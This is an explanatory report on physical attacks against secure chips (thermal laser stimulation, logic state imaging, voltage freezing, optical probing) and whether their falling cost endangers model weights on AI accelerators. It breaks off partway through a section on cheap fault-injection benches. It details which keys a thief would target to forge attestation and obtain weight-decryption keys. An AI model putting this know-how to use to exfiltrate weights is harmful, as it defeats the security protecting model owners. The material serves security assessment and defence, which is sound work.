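# The falling cost of physical attacks on secure chips and the security of AI accelerators that hold model weights

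## How accelerators hold weights and keys, and what counts as a physical attack

A physical attack on a chip is an attempt to learn or change what the chip holds by acting on the hardware, for example by tapping its connections, measuring its power draw, shining light into its silicon, or disturbing it to cause errors the attacker can exploit. Attackers and defenders developed most of these methods on bank cards, pay-TV decoders and the sealed modules that store banks' cryptographic keys. AI accelerators are a newer target. These are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. While an accelerator runs a model, it holds the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

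Equipment that reads or disturbs the inside of a working chip once cost up to a million dollars, which kept most people from using it. Some of it now costs far less. Whether this matters for model weights depends first on where the weights are held, in what form, and which keys protect them.

### The path from storage to the compute cores

The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on running models on machines that the model's owner does not trust. At one byte each, a trillion weights fill a terabyte, so a model that large has to be spread over several accelerators. Yin and Wang (2026) ran the measurements in *The Serialized Bridge* on a server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs, each with 288 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 2.3 terabytes.

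A careful owner stores the weights only in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key somewhere else. When the service starts, a program on the host server fetches the encrypted file. The host is a fairly ordinary computer, with a CPU and its own memory (DRAM), and the accelerators connect to it over PCIe, a standard high-speed link. In a server without special protection, the host decrypts the weights, and they are then unencrypted in the host's memory, on the PCIe link, and in the accelerator.

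The accelerator holds the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes HBM as effectively read-only during service. The host copies the weights in once, the processor reads them on every pass through the model, and nothing changes them while the service runs. The usual software also stores them in large unbroken blocks in a predictable order, so someone with a raw copy of the memory could work out where each layer begins without the software's own map.

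The weights move in pieces from HBM into SRAM, the fast memory on the processor chip, and then into the arithmetic units. A data-centre GPU has megabytes of SRAM and hundreds of gigabytes of HBM, so the SRAM holds only a small part of a large model at any moment. The arithmetic units need unencrypted numbers, so the weights are always readable somewhere inside a working accelerator. Techniques for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for models of this size.

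### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing is the industry's attempt to make the rest of the path unreadable, even to the machine's operator. The hardware sets aside an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and stops everything outside it, including the operating system and the administrator's tools, from reading or altering its contents. A GPU server has two such areas. The CPU isolates a virtual machine and encrypts its memory, and the GPU sets aside a protected region of its own.

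Isolation protects an owner only if they can tell a real TEE from an imitation. Attestation lets them check, because the chip produces a signed statement about its identity and the software it runs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how this works on NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. A verifying program first collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the individual GPU up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked. It then requests a report containing 64 measurement records, which include cryptographic fingerprints of firmware and settings, and compares them with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. If any record does not match, the GPU fails attestation.

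The owner's key server relies on this kind of evidence. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the TEE sends its signed statement with a new public key. If the statement checks out, the key server encrypts the weight-decryption key under that public key, so that only this TEE can decrypt it, and sends it back. The TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for transfer over PCIe, and puts them in a shared memory area called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches them and decrypts them into its protected memory.

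| Stage | Ordinary server | Confidential computing switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted, if the owner takes the trouble | Encrypted |
| Host memory | In the clear | Encrypted |
| Link from CPU to GPU (PCIe) | In the clear | Encrypted |
| Link between GPUs (NVLink) | In the clear | In the clear on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell |
| HBM | In the clear | In the clear on Hopper; sources conflict on Blackwell |
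| SRAM and arithmetic units | In the clear | In the clear |

The HBM row matters most here. On the H100, confidential computing controls who may read HBM but does not encrypt its contents. Gu and colleagues note that code and data must end up as plaintext in the GPU's memory for the GPU to work on them. Sources disagree about Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of performance and cost, says Blackwell's B100 encrypts its HBM, but could not test this because no cloud provider then offered the chip in confidential mode. Jain and colleagues describe HBM on both generations as access-controlled and unencrypted. Yin and Wang agree, and point out that matrix multiplication on a B300 runs at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed in confidential mode. That timing is weak evidence, since a fast enough encryption circuit might slow the chip just as little,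 and they rely on the study of the H100 for the design itself.

NVIDIA's documents suggest that Blackwell GPUs with HBM are more likely to hold data there as plaintext than as ciphertext, but only because they don't mention encrypting it. In its release notes, NVIDIA (2025) states that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips sit outside the processor package, encrypts traffic to that memory. The entry for the B200, which uses HBM, has no such statement. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) presents encryption between GPUs as a change from Hopper to Blackwell but doesn't mention any for HBM. NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, extends the protected domain to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, but that alone doesn't establish whether the memory inside the domain is encrypted.

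Jain and colleagues write that most inference, the everyday running of trained models, takes place without confidential computing (the right-hand column of the table), and they blame a slowdown of roughly 10 to 20 per cent. The size of that slowdown is disputed. Yin and Wang measured throughput losses of 13 to 27 per cent on Blackwell systems, while NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports about 1 to 8 per cent on a B300 server with tuned software.

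### The keys a chip holds

This arrangement uses several kinds of key, and what a thief would gain depends greatly on which one they stole. The details here are for NVIDIA's accelerators, and other makers' may differ.

NVIDIA burns a unique, permanent device identity key into fuses on each GPU during manufacture. According to Gu and colleagues, only one small security processor on the chip can read it. The key is used to authenticate the chip as a genuine NVIDIA GPU and does not encrypt weights.

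The attestation key signs the attestation reports. The chip derives this key from its fused secret and measurements of the firmware it has started, so altered firmware should produce a different key. The device identity key signs the attestation key's certificate.

Link encryption protects data crossing PCIe with session keys. When a confidential session begins, the driver on the CPU and a processor on the GPU agree on a master secret and derive the other keys from it. Gu and colleagues counted 32 keys on the H100 for the engines that copy bulk data and 12 for control channels and error messages. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

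Memory encryption has its own keys. Each confidential virtual machine gets a temporary key, which the CPU's memory controller uses to encrypt and decrypt all data passing between the processor and the host's DRAM.

The last key decrypts the stored weights. It belongs to the model's owner, not to the chip, and enters the TEE only after attestation succeeds.

A stolen session key decrypts the traffic of only one session, and only for someone who also recorded that traffic. Someone who extracted a signing key, however, could sign a false report, and a key server that accepted the report would send the weight-decryption key to a machine with no protection. NVIDIA can revoke a compromised chip's certificate, but only after someone notices the compromise.

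Weights also take up far more space than keys. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, and a trillion one-byte weights are about 30 billion times larger. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks and defences, lists the volume of the weights as one reason why recovering a model from an accelerator is harder than recovering a key from a cryptographic chip. An attacker with a slow, delicate method of reading a chip would do better to target a key.

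### Classes of physical attack

Engineers sort physical attacks by how far they intrude on the chip. A non-invasive attack leaves the package closed and works through pins, power supply, emissions or neighbouring components. A semi-invasive attack opens the package to expose the silicon but leaves the circuit intact. The attacker may use light, for example. An invasive attack makes physical contact with the circuit or alters it. In microprobing, which is invasive, the attacker touches a fine needle to a wire inside the chip and reads the values it carries.

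The simplest thing an attacker can do once in position is read stored data. SRAM needs power to keep its contents, but it can retain a trace of them after the power is off. *Tamper Resistance*, a textbook chapter by Ross Anderson, describes a bank security module that had kept the same master keys in SRAM for so many years that the values had burned in. When the module powered up again, about 90 per cent of the relevant bits came back as they had been, which was enough to recover the keys. An attacker can also read data in transit by tapping a connection. A bus interposer, a device placed between a memory module and its socket, observes traffic this way without anyone opening a chip.

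Fault injection briefly disturbs a chip to cause an error that helps the attacker. Lee and colleagues give the example of a clock signal glitch that makes a processor skip an instruction. If that instruction would have rejected unsigned firmware, the processor runs the firmware.

A side channel leaks information by a route other than the intended output. A circuit's power consumption depends on the data it handles, so someone who measures the power closely enough can infer something about the data, and may recover the key from a cryptographic circuit. The signal is harder to interpret on accelerators because many arithmetic units work on different numbers at once. Lee and colleagues observe that this is why many published attacks on accelerators recover a model's general architecture and not its individual weights.

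The two ways of sorting are independent of each other. For example, an attacker can use light either to read a circuit or to disrupt it. Several of the results on on-chip memory come from laser stimulation, in which the attacker shines a laser on the circuit and measures the circuit's electrical response to infer what it stores.

Light reaches a chip's transistors most easily through the back. The transistors are formed in one face of a slice of silicon, under many layers of metal wiring that, on a modern processor, are dense enough to block nearly all light from that side. The opposite face is bare silicon, which absorbs a photon strongly only if the photon has enough energy to lift an electron across the material's band gap, about 1.12 electronvolts. A photon's energy in electronvolts is roughly 1.24 divided by its wavelength in micrometres, so the threshold is near 1.1 micrometres. Visible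 light, at 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres, is well above the threshold energy and is absorbed close to the surface, which is why silicon looks opaque. Infrared light with a wavelength somewhat longer than 1.1 micrometres passes through largely unabsorbed and reaches the transistors from behind.

Chip makers specify which of these attacks a product should withstand in a threat model. NVIDIA's covers what Nertney and Mandakolathur call basic physical attacks, such as interposers on PCIe or on the host's memory, and excludes sophisticated ones. Gu and colleagues list opening the package to probe internal connections or HBM among the exclusions, because this is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Difficulty depends partly on cost, and the Confidential Computing Consortium, the field's industry body, acknowledges this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote its aim as making access to protected data "not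 an economically or logically viable attack". A chip that meets this standard can later fail it, without any change to the chip, because the attack has become cheaper.

### The argument from falling cost to exposed weights

The worry that follows from all this has four premises.

1. Physical attacks on secure chips are getting cheaper, in equipment and in skill, so that more people can carry them out.
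2. The attacks carry over to AI accelerators, which are larger, denser and differently packaged than most of the chips on which researchers have shown them.
3. An attacker can get to the accelerator, or to the server around it, for long enough and with enough freedom to do the work.
4. What the attacker reads there gives access to the weights, either because it is the weights or because it is a key that leads to them.

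If all four hold, the falling price of laboratory equipment puts model weights at risk from people who could not have threatened them before. The argument fails if any one of them is false. A cheap attack on a smartcard proves little about a GPU with hundreds of gigabytes of HBM, and an attack that works on a GPU on a laboratory bench may be useless against one in a guarded hall. A key read from a chip doesn't expose any weights if it expired with the last session.

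The first two premises concern laboratory technique and chip design. The third is mostly about buildings, staff and contracts, and the answer changes completely if the data centre's operator is the attacker. The fourth depends on the details of key management. A design choice such as encrypting HBM, or refusing to trust a single chip's signature, could defeat the argument even if the other three premises held.

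## Reading on-chip memory through the back of the chip

When a new chip misbehaves, its designers look for the faulty transistor among billions by examining the chip through its back with infrared light and specialized microscopes. The industry calls this failure analysis. Security researchers later used the same microscopes on memory that holds keys and found that they could read some of it. Their results concern SRAM and registers, which hold small amounts of data that a circuit is working on. HBM is different because it stores each bit as a charge on a capacitor.

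### Why a stored bit is visible

An SRAM cell stores one bit in two inverters, each of which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Each inverter's output is the other's input, so the pair settles into one of two stable states and stays there while it has power. Each inverter has two transistors, one connected to the supply voltage and one to ground, and in a settled cell exactly one of the two is on. A cell holding a 1 has one inverter's supply transistor and the other's ground transistor on, while a cell holding a 0 has the remaining two on instead.

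A 1 and a 0 are therefore mirror images in the silicon, and anyone who can tell which transistors are on can read the bit. They don't need the chip's own read circuitry, so they can read the key even though the designer left out any electrical path for reading it.

Thermal laser stimulation finds the transistors that are on by scanning the memory with an infrared laser, whose main effect is heat, and measuring the chip's supply current at each point. Warming one end of a transistor produces a small voltage there (the Seebeck effect). If the transistor is on, this voltage reaches the cell's other inverter and slightly turns on a transistor that should be off, so a little more current leaks from supply to ground. Heating a transistor that is off doesn't change the current, because the voltage has no closed path. In the resulting map of the current, one of the two diagonal pairs of transistors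 in each cell appears bright, depending on the bit stored.

In laser logic state imaging, the attacker makes the supply voltage ripple at a known frequency and measures the light reflected from the chip. The electric field inside each transistor that is on ripples at the same frequency, and so does the light the transistor reflects. Transistors that are off hardly respond, so filtering the reflection for that frequency leaves an image of the transistors that are on. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues, 2020) describes the technique as an extension of optical probing, an older method that detects a signal only while it is switching.

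Photon emission analysis works without a laser, using a very sensitive camera to collect the faint light that transistors give off when current flows through them. A single switching event rarely produces a photon, so the chip has to repeat the same operation many times. An idle cell is visible only if it leaks a fairly large current.

*Comparative Assessment of Optical Techniques for Semi-Invasive SRAM Data Read-out* (2018) reports that all three methods read the one-kilobyte SRAM of a commercial microcontroller, though success depended strongly on the chip's supply voltage. Thermal stimulation needs a power line quiet enough for a tiny change in current to be detectable. Logic state imaging works on a busier chip but needs control over the supply voltage and a more expensive microscope. Both need the stored data to stay the same for the whole scan, which lasts far longer than one clock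 cycle.

### The 2018 key recovery

In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (2018), Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues read a complete cryptographic key from a modern chip. Earlier laser attacks had read memory through the front of microcontrollers with far larger features, about 900 nanometres in some cases, but the wiring of a modern chip blocks that route. Experiments with thermal stimulation in 2013 had shown only that the map changed when the stored data changed.

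The 2018 target was a Kintex UltraScale, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) from Xilinx, now part of AMD. Customers define an FPGA's circuits after manufacture by loading a configuration file called a bitstream. The bitstream contains the customer's design, so many products store it encrypted, and the FPGA holds the decryption key. The Kintex UltraScale was made on a 20-nanometre process (smaller numbers mean newer manufacturing generations) and kept its 256-bit key in battery-backed SRAM, which retains its contents when the main power is off.

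Lohrke and colleagues attacked the chip in that condition, with only the battery supply live. Only the key memory drew on that supply, so there was little noise, and the chip's defences had no power. Xilinx had added a counter that could erase the key after too many restarts, which hampers attacks that need many repetitions, but a single scan of a chip that is off does not trigger it. The team tested seven keys of their own choosing, and their software read every bit correctly.

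They report that developing the attack took under seven hours and that extracting each further key takes under 15 minutes. The seven hours count only time at the microscope, which they logged because an attacker would probably rent one by the hour. That time went into finding the memory and working out which cell held which bit, on a board the team controlled. It excludes writing the software and, more importantly, the years of experience behind the work. The figure is therefore good evidence that a skilled team needs little laboratory time, but weak evidence about what a newcomer could do.

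Lohrke and colleagues also report that the attack is more limited when customers use Xilinx's option to store the key in encrypted form, under a second key that is the same for the whole chip family. An attacker who reads the memory then gets only the encrypted key, which would be enough to clone the product onto another chip of the same family but not to read or alter the design.

The other limit is that the attack targeted large, less advanced memory cells on an otherwise advanced chip. Each battery-backed cell measured about 2.8 by 3.1 micrometres, nearly a hundred times the area of the roughly 0.3 by 0.3 micrometre cells the team had expected for SRAM on a 20-nanometre chip. Xilinx probably made them large so that they would be reliable and leak very little current over years on a battery.

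### Reading chips without knowing the layout

Two later papers weakened defences that designers had relied on. The first of these defences was masking, which splits a secret value into random shares so that the circuit never holds the whole value. The shares reveal nothing unless someone has all of them, and the circuit picks new ones every time. Masking works well against an attacker who has a few probes or who must average over many runs, but a laser image captures every register at once and needs no averaging.

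In 2020, Krachenfels and colleagues used logic state imaging to extract full keys from masked encryption circuits on an FPGA made on a 60-nanometre process. One image was enough when they knew which registers held the shares. Otherwise, they took several images at successive clock cycles and used a program to search for the key that fitted all of them. The attacker's work would grow only in proportion to the number of shares. The method requires the clock to stop, or the values to stay in the registers after the encryption finishes.

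The second defence was complexity, since chip makers have tended to assume that a key is hard to find among billions of transistors whose arrangement only they know. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption with machine learning. The team wrote hundreds of random, known keys into a chip of their own, took an image after writing each one, and trained image-recognition networks to predict each bit of the key. The networks got no information about where the key was or what a stored 1 looked like. They tried this method on three chips.

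| Memory | Process | Approximate cell size | Method | Target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-backed memory of a Xilinx Kintex UltraScale FPGA | 20 nm | 2.8 × 3.1 µm | Thermal laser stimulation | 256-bit key |
| SRAM of a Texas Instruments MSP430 microcontroller | 180 nm | 2.5 × 1.9 µm | Laser logic state imaging | 512 key bits among 8,192 |
| Registers of an Intel Cyclone IV FPGA | 60 nm | 7 × 9 µm | Laser logic state imaging | 16 bits per image |

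The microcontroller was the most realistic test, because the key shared its memory with other data. With the rest of the memory set to zero, the networks located all 512 key bits from 300 images. The team then trained separate networks to read three of those bits, and about 100 images were enough for perfect accuracy. Random data in the rest of the memory made the attack much harder. The team took 821 images over about 178 hours of measurement. They located all but 12 of the key bits in the right part of the image, and those 12 in a neighbouring part. However, two of the three bits they tried to read had clearly worse accuracy. The results strongly support the claim that an attacker can find a key without a map of the chip. The paper's conclusion that the whole key can be read from a memory full of other data is a fairly plausible extrapolation.

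The team also tested the networks only on images from the same chip they had trained them on, though they had held those images back from training. They expected two chips of the same model to differ by less than the noise between measurements, which may well be right, but they didn't check. Training requires a chip into which the attacker can write keys at will, so an attacker can't train the networks to read a key that the maker has permanently burned into fuses, which is how NVIDIA stores the identity keys of its GPUs. Krachenfels and colleagues point out that a fused key often serves only to decrypt other keys, which do end up in ordinary registers.

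They expect the effort to grow in proportion to the amount of data. One image of the microcontroller's 1,024 bytes took 13 minutes. At that pace, one image of a megabyte would take about nine days, and the contents would have to stay unchanged throughout, so keys are a far more realistic target than weights.

The same imaging can help defenders. In *Trojan Awakener*, Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021) compared images of FPGAs taken before and after possible tampering with their configuration. They could detect a change as small as one logic gate on FPGAs made on 28- and 20-nanometre processes. Spotting a difference between two images is easier than reading unknown data, so this result doesn't show that an attacker could recover secrets from those circuits.

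### Holding the data still

A working chip changes its registers on every clock cycle, which makes them hard to read with any method that takes minutes. Many secure chips generate their clock internally, where an attacker can't simply switch it off, and some erase their keys if the clock stops. Until recently, these features looked like a solid defence against reading a chip in operation.

Mitard, Khalaj Monfared and colleagues (2025), in *Chypnosis*, found a way round it on AMD FPGAs made on a 28-nanometre process. A very sudden drop in the supply voltage stopped the transistors from switching, but the memory and registers kept their contents. The clock and voltage sensors they tested didn't trigger an erasure in time. They then recovered secret bits by laser logic state imaging and by a radio-frequency measurement through the power lines, which uses no light. According to Ruhr University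 Bochum's *Researchers Uncover New Security Vulnerability in FPGA Chips* (2025), the attack also got past the alarm system of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design that the researchers ran on an FPGA.

AMD accepted the finding in a September 2025 bulletin, *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs*, which lists two FPGA families as affected and a dozen other product families as under investigation. AMD writes that an attacker who has frozen the chip has unlimited time to extract the data, and that the attack can in general work on any chip that doesn't clear its secrets when the voltage drops. It adds that a well-designed application keeps a decryption key in registers only briefly, which limits what a frozen chip would contain.

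A year later, *Chypothermia* (Khojasteh Dana, Butler and colleagues, 2026) stopped the clock by cooling the chip. On devices made on 28- and 16-nanometre processes, low temperatures disabled the circuits that generate and monitor the clock, while the digital part of the chip kept its data. This extends the freezing step to a newer generation of chips, but not the reading step, because the paper's threat model assumes that an attacker can image the frozen registers with a laser.

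### Reading data after the chip has decrypted it

An attacker may be able to get an encrypted design without the key, because the FPGA has to decrypt the bitstream to use it, and the plaintext then exists inside the chip. In *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017) used optical probing to pick up the decrypted bitstream on the chip. Optical probing only works on signals that repeat, however, and restart counters like those in Xilinx's UltraScale chips make that repetition much harder to get.

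In 2026 AMD published two bulletins about the same kind of exposure in its older 7-series FPGAs. The first, *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (February 2026), confirms that an attacker could recover plaintext configuration data from encrypted bitstreams. A reliability feature exposes the data. Radiation occasionally flips a bit in an FPGA's configuration memory, so the chip can be set to re-read that memory continually and check it for errors. The memory holds the decrypted configuration, and each check sends the same data past the same point. Optical probing needs this repetition, and the feature provides it without restarting the chip.

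In *Leakback CRC*, Seifert, Paar and colleagues (2026) used such a leak to reconstruct the full netlist, meaning every circuit element in the customer's design and how the elements connect. This is far more information than a 32-byte key. They could not recover data that changes while the design runs, because the error check doesn't cover it. AMD's February bulletin credits seven other researchers, so two groups appear to have worked separately on much the same leak.

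AMD published the second bulletin, *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026), in September. Some customers build their own decryption in the programmable part of the FPGA instead of using the built-in decryption. Their design then sends the decrypted data through an internal port to reconfigure other parts of the chip. A researcher showed on an Artix-7 FPGA that optical probing can recover the plaintext as it crosses that port. AMD believes the same exposure applies in principle to its other 7-series devices and to the related Zynq-7000 chips when customers use them this way.

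AMD doesn't dispute either result, but it treats both attacks as outside what these chips are meant to withstand. It says the second requires unrestricted access to the back of the silicon and the kind of equipment found in failure-analysis laboratories.

### What the attacks depend on

So far, few published papers have reported reading whole keys optically from commercial chips. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of research on hardware reverse engineering, cites the 2017 and 2018 papers as its examples of optical attacks that leak FPGA keys. Experiments since those two years have extended the methods but share most of the same conditions.

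The researchers always had the chip on a microscope stage, wired to their own instruments. No one has done this remotely or on a server in use. In several cases they also relied on another chip of the same model that they could program freely, which is easy to get if the model is on general sale.

The attacks also needed a clear view of the silicon, which is becoming easier to get. Many modern chips come in flip-chip packages, which mount the silicon face down and leave its back side on top, sometimes with nothing over it. Krachenfels and colleagues observe that this packaging is becoming more common for processes of 20 nanometres and below. The 20-nanometre FPGA came this way and needed no preparation, which is why Lohrke and colleagues call their attack non-invasive. The microcontroller and the 60-nanometre FPGA had to be taken out of their packages first.

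These attacks required the data to either stay unchanged or repeat. In the 2018 attack, the data stayed unchanged because the chip was off. In the 7-series attacks, it repeated because the chip kept moving the same data. The freezing attacks make it easier to meet this requirement on chips that don't clear their secrets fast enough.

The condition that has held up best is size. There is a limit to how small a spot a laser can focus to, and the wavelengths that pass through silicon are long compared with modern transistors. Amini, Kiyan and colleagues, several of whom have carried out these attacks, say that shrinking circuits and long wavelengths together are a challenge for optical methods. The spot in the 2021 machine-learning experiments was about 1 micrometre across, and the paper on those experiments cites lenses that can resolve about 0.2 micrometres. *Extracting signals in crosstalk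 environments through Laser Perturbation Probing* (2026), a conference talk from October, describes transistors smaller than 50 nanometres on processes below 10 nanometres, so that several fall within one spot and their signals mix. The talk also proposes a way to separate these signals for fault-finding, so the limit may move.

An attacker may also be able to resolve a structure without being able to read a bit from it. Lohrke and colleagues estimated that their setup could read SRAM cells down to about 2 micrometres across, and that the best lens then available would bring this to just under half a micrometre. That is still larger than the 0.3-micrometre cells they expected in the ordinary SRAM of the chip they attacked. They also warned that newer transistor designs might respond differently to heating. Krachenfels and colleagues were more optimistic about cells smaller than the laser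 spot. They reasoned that an attacker only needs the image to differ in some way between a 0 and a 1, but they had not tested any cells that small.

*Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024) applied laser probing to a newer kind of chip, an FPGA assembled from several pieces of silicon, and located the circuits that drive the wires between them. Locating those circuits is different from reading dense memory cells, and readout has been demonstrated only on older processes or on unusually large cells. A recent manufacturing process still doesn't guarantee that a key is safe, because the chip can contain a few large, readable cells and its maker may have stored the key in them.

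## What a physical attack costs, and how far the cost has fallen

The kind of laser microscope used to read an FPGA's key in 2018 sells for about $500,000 to $1 million, but renting one for long enough to develop the attack costs thousands of dollars (Krachenfels, Dietz and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout*). A claim that physical attacks have become cheaper therefore means little unless it specifies which cost has fallen and for which attackers.

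### What counts as cost

People mostly quote the cost of equipment, because equipment has list prices. An attacker can buy it new or second-hand, rent it, or borrow it from a university. Renting is far cheaper for someone who needs a machine for a day, but it means taking the target chip to someone else's laboratory, where the staff may operate the machine. For that reason, a thief with a stolen chip might well pay more to own a machine.

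The other requirements are harder to price. Attackers need the expertise to find a weakness and run the instruments. They also need time, both in paid labour and in calendar days. The calendar days can matter more, because a key is worthless once it expires. Attackers need spare samples of the chip to practise on, and they often destroy them. Finally, they need access to the particular chip that holds the secret, which buying identical chips does not give them.

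Attackers can trade some of these requirements for others. A cheaper machine may take longer, and a published description of an attack can replace months of expert work.

### How evaluators score an attack

Smartcard evaluators put numbers on most of these costs. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, they give each attack a score called its attack potential, which is higher for attacks that take more effort. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the scoring factors for the Union's certification scheme.

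The evaluation laboratory attacks the product, identifies the easiest successful attack, and gives that attack two scores, which it adds together. The identification score measures the effort of finding the attack and showing that it works. The exploitation score measures the effort of repeating it on another copy of the product, which is assumed to be done by a different attacker who has the first attacker's instructions.

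| Factor | Range it covers | Points for finding | Points for repeating | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour to over four months | 0–6 | 0–10 | 5 + 3 |
| Expertise | No skill to experts in several fields | 0–7 | 0–6 | 5 + 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public documents to secrets that a few employees hold | 0–9 | 0–5 | 0 + 0 |
| Access | Under 10 samples to over 100 | 0–3 | 0–6 | 0 + 0 |
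| Equipment | None to several kinds of rare machine | 0–7 | 0–8 | 5 + 6 |
| Special samples | Ordinary chips to closely held ones with defences off or known secrets inside | 0–9 | None | 0 |

In the invented example, experts need more than a month to find the attack, and a competent operator can repeat it within a day. The work requires only public documents and a handful of chips, plus a machine that costs more than €200,000. The attack scores 26 points in total.

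ENISA sorts equipment mainly by purchase price. Tools up to €10,000 are standard, those from €10,000 to €200,000 are specialized, and anything more expensive is bespoke. If the machine in the example became cheap enough to count as specialized, the total would drop from 26 points to 22, and if it became standard, to 18. The machine's price could therefore fall by 95 per cent or more while the attack lost less than a third of its points. The points are a committee's judgement and don't convert into money, but the proportion seems about right for work that depends so much on skill. ENISA warns that its price bands give the cost of a tool, not of an attack, and notes that few people can operate the most expensive machines well.

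The scores also depend on how long a secret stays useful. ENISA gives the example of a card whose keys the issuer cancels within days of a reported loss, which makes a week-long attack useless. If the card holds a key that the whole system shares, even a year-long attack may be worthwhile. The same distinction applies to an accelerator, where link keys last only one session but the identity key in the fuses is permanent.

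An attack's rating can fall even if prices stay the same, because the certification body eventually treats a technique as established and stops counting the effort of inventing it. This is reasonable, since the next attacker can read about the technique instead of discovering it.

Some of the scheme's assumptions suit smartcards better than accelerators. The scheme adds no points for using up to nine samples, which makes sense when a sample is a bank card. A data-centre accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, so nine of them could cost more than the laser. The scheme also assumes that the attacker can obtain the product and work on it without a time limit, and it has no factor for getting a chip out of a guarded building.

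### How repetition changes the bill

The distinction between finding and repeating can be written as a formula. If finding an attack costs *F* and each use of it costs *r*, then an attacker who uses it on *n* targets pays, per target,

*F*/*n* + *r*.

The numbers below are invented. It costs $300,000 to find the attack, including $200,000 for equipment, and each use costs another $5,000. In the last column, the equipment costs $20,000 and the other costs stay the same.

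| Targets | Cost per target, expensive equipment | Cost per target, cheap equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $305,000 | $125,000 |
| 10 | $35,000 | $17,000 |
| 100 | $8,000 | $6,200 |
| 1,000 | $5,300 | $5,120 |

Cheaper equipment most helps an attacker with few targets. Someone who sells pirated pay-TV cards can spread the cost of a laboratory over thousands of them, but a thief who wants a model's weights needs only one copy, so the whole cost goes toward attacking one or two chips. In this respect, cheaper equipment matters more for model weights than for most of the secrets that chips have traditionally held.

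The cost of getting access to a chip can wipe out much of the benefit of a cheaper attack. Suppose that reaching the right accelerator costs a further $1 million in bribes, preparation and risk (also an invented figure). The cost of a single theft then falls only from about $1.3 million to $1.1 million. If half of all attempts destroy the chip, the expected cost of a successful attack doubles, and a thief who could reach only one chip may not get another try.

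At the other extreme, *r* can be close to zero. When the first attack yields a master key that every copy of the product shares, ENISA gives no points for repetition, because the instructions can include the key and nobody has to extract it again.

Publishing an attack lowers *F* for everyone except the researchers who developed it. An attacker who follows the published method still needs the equipment and some practice, but skips the months of failed attempts. ENISA calls its assumption of fully shared instructions a worst case, since rival criminal groups may have good reasons not to share, but academic researchers routinely publish their attacks.

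### The same key on cheaper equipment

The 2020 study by Krachenfels and colleagues is the clearest evidence that the price has fallen. They reasoned that a failure-analysis microscope has many features an attacker doesn't need, such as very fast scanning and support for whole wafers. Thermal laser stimulation needs only a laser spot that moves across the chip and a way to measure the supply current. The team adapted a commercial station designed for laser fault injection so that it could be used for reading, and put the price of the complete setup at under $110,000.

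They tried it on the FPGA model from which a key had been extracted in 2018, and recovered the full 256-bit key. The scan took about 7 minutes, compared with 1.2 minutes on the expensive microscope. Scanning the one-kilobyte memory of a Texas Instruments microcontroller took 43 minutes, compared with 4.8 on the microscope, and part of the image blurred because the chip and the apparatus drifted. The team could use the station to distinguish a stored 1 from a stored 0 in a single cell, but did not read the whole memory.

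The comparison is fair because both setups use the same method on the same target and get the same result. The equipment became roughly five to ten times cheaper, but the scan is slower. On the smartcard scale, the tool would move from bespoke to specialized, and the equipment score would fall from 11 points to 7.

The study is more informative about repeating the attack than about finding it. The team already knew which spot in the key memory held which bit, because the 2018 work with the expensive microscope had produced that map. Nothing in the results suggests that the cheaper station couldn't have produced the map, but the team didn't have to show that it could.

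Even after the study, renting a station for a single attack, at a few thousand dollars, is still cheaper than buying one for $110,000. The cheaper station helps people who want their own machine because they intend to use it often or don't want witnesses. Krachenfels and colleagues point out that it fits on one desk and is probably easier to buy.

With the same lens, both machines resolve about 1 micrometre. The expensive microscope can also take an additional lens that improves this roughly fourfold, which matters more on newer chips. The team did not use such a lens on their station. The cells in this key memory are unusually large, so the result is weak evidence of what $110,000 would achieve on small ones.

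### Cheap lasers that cause faults

The price of fault injection has fallen much further. A short laser pulse frees electrons in a few transistors and makes one transistor switch when it shouldn't. The attacker only has to hit a sensitive area at the right moment and see whether the chip misbehaves in a useful way, and doesn't need an image of every memory cell.

Most of the cost used to be in the optics. The Donjon is the security laboratory of Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency. Its *Mounting a low-cost laser bench* (2022) names microscope lenses and precise positioning as the expensive parts. The Donjon already owned a high-end bench and designed a simpler one for work that needed less accuracy.

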